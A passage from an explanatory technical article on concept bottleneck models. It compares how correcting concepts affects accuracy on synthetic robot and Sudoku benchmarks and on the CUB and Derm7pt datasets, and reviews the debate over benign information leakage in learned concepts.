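Skirzyński and colleagues intend their robot and Sudoku benchmarks for diagnosing models, not ranking them, and warn that absolute accuracies may be higher than on real data. But they expect the explanation of a failure to carry over. An experimenter who changes one factor at a time can trace a result to a mechanism, and the result should recur in any real task with the same mechanism.

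Skirzyński and colleagues tested one result on real data. On the synthetic robots, correcting a model's concepts had helped if people chose and labelled the concepts, and hurt if an automatic method did. The real datasets were part of CUB and Derm7pt, a set of about 2,000 skin lesion images in which clinicians had annotated seven concepts used to diagnose melanoma. For each dataset, the researchers trained one CBM on human annotations and one label-free CBM on concept labels from CLIP.

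| Data and source of concept labels | Accuracy before corrections | Up to one concept corrected | All concepts corrected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt, clinicians | 69.0% | 72.5% | 83.8% | +14.8 points |
| Derm7pt, CLIP | 69.7% | 62.4% | 68.8% | −0.9 points |
| CUB, human annotators | 39.6% | 43.6% | 70.6% | +31.0 points |
| CUB, CLIP | 84.8% | 83.6% | 44.5% | −40.3 points |

The direction of the effect carried over to real data, but its size did not. On the robots, correcting all concepts raised the CBM's accuracy by 7.5 and 8.1 points with the two hand-made concept sets and lowered it by 6 to 18 points with the three automatic ones. With label-free concepts, it lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on Derm7pt and 40.3 on the other real dataset. The loss on Derm7pt was larger when users could correct up to two concepts, with accuracy down to 60.0%.

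The CUB figures warrant particular caution because they come from a single training run on 25 species with about 1,400 photographs. The experiment used the original annotations of individual birds, which helps explain why the CBM with human labels started at only 39.6%.

It is still unclear whether leakage also explains the loss on real data. On the robots, Skirzyński and colleagues attributed the loss to leakage after giving the models their own rounded answers. They don't report this control for Derm7pt or CUB. The loss on real data could have another cause, such as a mismatch between what a concept's name represents in CLIP and what a clinician means by it. The control doesn't require knowing the true leak, so researchers could run it on any real dataset.

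On the robots, ProbCBM responded poorly to corrections and the standard CBM gained much more. On a version of CUB with 22 of the 112 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga found that ProbCBM responded about as well as an independently trained CBM, or better. The ranking therefore did not carry over, but the explanation for the robot result may still be right. ProbCBM failed on robots partly because its detector couldn't recognise some concepts, so the vectors for "present" and "absent" became nearly identical. The bird concepts are much easier to detect, with an average concept AUC of about 0.94 for the two CBM variants for which Espinosa Zarlenga gives figures. One could test the explanation directly by measuring the distance between ProbCBM's two vectors for each bird concept and checking whether corrections help least where the vectors are closest.

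Two tasks can also look alike without sharing a mechanism. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude from the robots that no architecture can make up for a missing concept. On the incomplete version of CUB, though, a Hybrid CBM with extra unnamed units was 26 points more accurate than an independently trained CBM. The results differ because training never rewarded a model for encoding the robots' new foot shapes, whereas the missing bird concepts are visible in the training photographs and help to identify the species. An evaluator therefore has to know both that a concept is missing and whether it varied in the training data, which is easy to check for a generator and often impossible for real images.

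Skirzyński and colleagues' own example of a shared mechanism is document checking. A document is valid only if it meets many conditions, just as a Sudoku board is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are correct, so small detection errors should add up in both tasks. The direction of this effect probably does carry over. Its size depends on a further detail, whether the errors occur together:

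| Accuracy per Sudoku concept | Boards with an error if errors were independent | Boards with an error, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 50% | 25% |
| 92.3% | 89% | 59% |

The middle column is an original calculation. Fewer boards contain an error than would if errors were independent, probably because one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block at once. The conditions on a tax form may overlap less, in which case a larger share of documents would contain an error at the same detection accuracy.

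The argument can also apply to language models. Skirzyński and colleagues count "typed decision models" as concept bottlenecks. In these systems, a language model answers a fixed list of questions, giving a probability for each possible answer, and a rule turns the answers into a decision. If the developer hasn't trained the language model on the final decision, the leakage that joint training rewards shouldn't arise. A rule that uses only the chosen answers works like a hard CBM. But if the rule uses the probabilities, they may carry information beyond the answers, as soft scores do in a sequentially trained CBM.

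### The dispute over benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues in an ICML position paper that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because real concept sets are usually incomplete. He disputes the assumption made so far that a lower leakage score is better.

His definition of benign leakage divides each learned concept ĉᵢ into two parts. An intervention changes the part c̄ᵢ and leaves the rest, Rᵢ, alone. The leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

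- **Sufficiency:** I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c). Together, the parts that interventions leave alone contain all the information about the task that the input has and the true concepts lack.
- **Localisation:** I(y; c̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ), where −i means "all concepts except i". Once everything else is known, the part that an intervention changes is as informative about the task as the true concept.

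For example, suppose the animal classifier reports fur and tail as exactly 0 or 1 and has a third, unnamed unit that detects retractable claws. A user can correct the fur value without disturbing the information that separates cats from dogs. In the original version, that information was in the difference between 0.97 and 0.99, so correcting the value destroyed it. If we count the unnamed unit as part of the learned concepts, the conditional measure is 0.5 bits in both versions, so it shows how much information leaks but not whether the leak does harm.

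Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising L_int, the task loss with all concepts set to their true values, achieves sufficiency under certain assumptions. The head then receives c and R, so with the usual cross-entropy loss, its lowest possible loss is

H(y | c, R) = H(y | c) − I(y; R | c)

H(y | c) depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by increasing I(y; R | c). But the proof assumes that interventions are already localised. For localisation, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on the hypothesis that networks prefer simple solutions and that keeping a concept where interventions change it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. Some evidence supports this. When he trained an ordinary network with L_int but without any concept loss, the neurons that stood in for concepts came to predict them with an average AUC of 0.81, well above chance but well below the CBMs' 0.94.

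He also tested L_int on four more tasks: CUB with all 312 attributes, CIFAR-10's object photographs with automatically generated concepts, animal photographs with only 9 of their 85 concepts, and a scene dataset with 717 classes. On all four, leaky models that keep their extra information during an intervention responded well to corrections. Jointly trained soft CBMs lose that information when a user corrects a score. On the animal photographs, they started out more accurate than an independently trained CBM but became less accurate with corrections.

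Parisini and colleagues had argued against leakage before this paper appeared. One of their examples is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. If the model encodes signs of spread in the score for tumour grade, a clinician who corrects the grade also changes this hidden information, so the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

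Benign leakage would solve this problem, because the correction would leave the information about spread alone. But the clinician still couldn't see that the recommendation depends on signs of spread, or check whether the model had judged them correctly.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete concept set, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This is doubtful, because a hard CBM with perfect concepts computes its prediction from the displayed values alone. A user can trace that prediction completely even if it is wrong, although an incomplete set can't explain the correct answer. His stronger reply is that a partial explanation of an accurate model may be more useful than a full explanation of an inaccurate one. Which is better depends on whether users need to check individual decisions or mainly need the right answer.

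He also compared the heads of the two models to see whether they use concepts the same way. For each bird species, he listed the five units with the largest weights. The lists of the leaky Hybrid CBM and the independently trained CBM shared 4.31 units on average, nearly as many as those of two independently trained CBMs (4.45). Without L_int, the overlap was 2.01. The overlap of 4.31 shows that the leaky model gives the named concepts similar importance relative to one another, but it is little evidence about the combined effect of the model's 500 unnamed units. If all units vary equally and independently, 500 units with a tenth of the weight each cause as much variation in the result as five units with the full weight. The 26-point gain in accuracy suggests that the unnamed units matter a great deal.

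Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the safety concerns that leaky models may respond badly to corrections when the data changes and may learn misleading cues, but he regards such cues as a general problem of neural networks. That may be a good reason to study the cues separately, but it doesn't make a leaky concept score any safer to use.

The Hybrid CBM also shows that S_int could fail badly as a reference for CTL and ICL. After several corrections, the Hybrid CBM was more accurate than the independently trained CBM with every concept corrected. If it is still more accurate once all concepts are corrected, its S_int is negative, which is a better score than the 0 that a model without leakage gets.

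The correlation of 0.72 on CUB therefore applies to the kinds of models that Parisini and colleagues compared, and it might not hold if the training changes. Researchers could test this by adding soft CBMs trained with L_int to the same comparison. These models' S_int should fall towards 0, because L_int trains the head on the true concepts. If the learned concepts still leak before an intervention, a correct leakage score should stay high. The correlation with S_int would then drop, which would be evidence for the leakage score.
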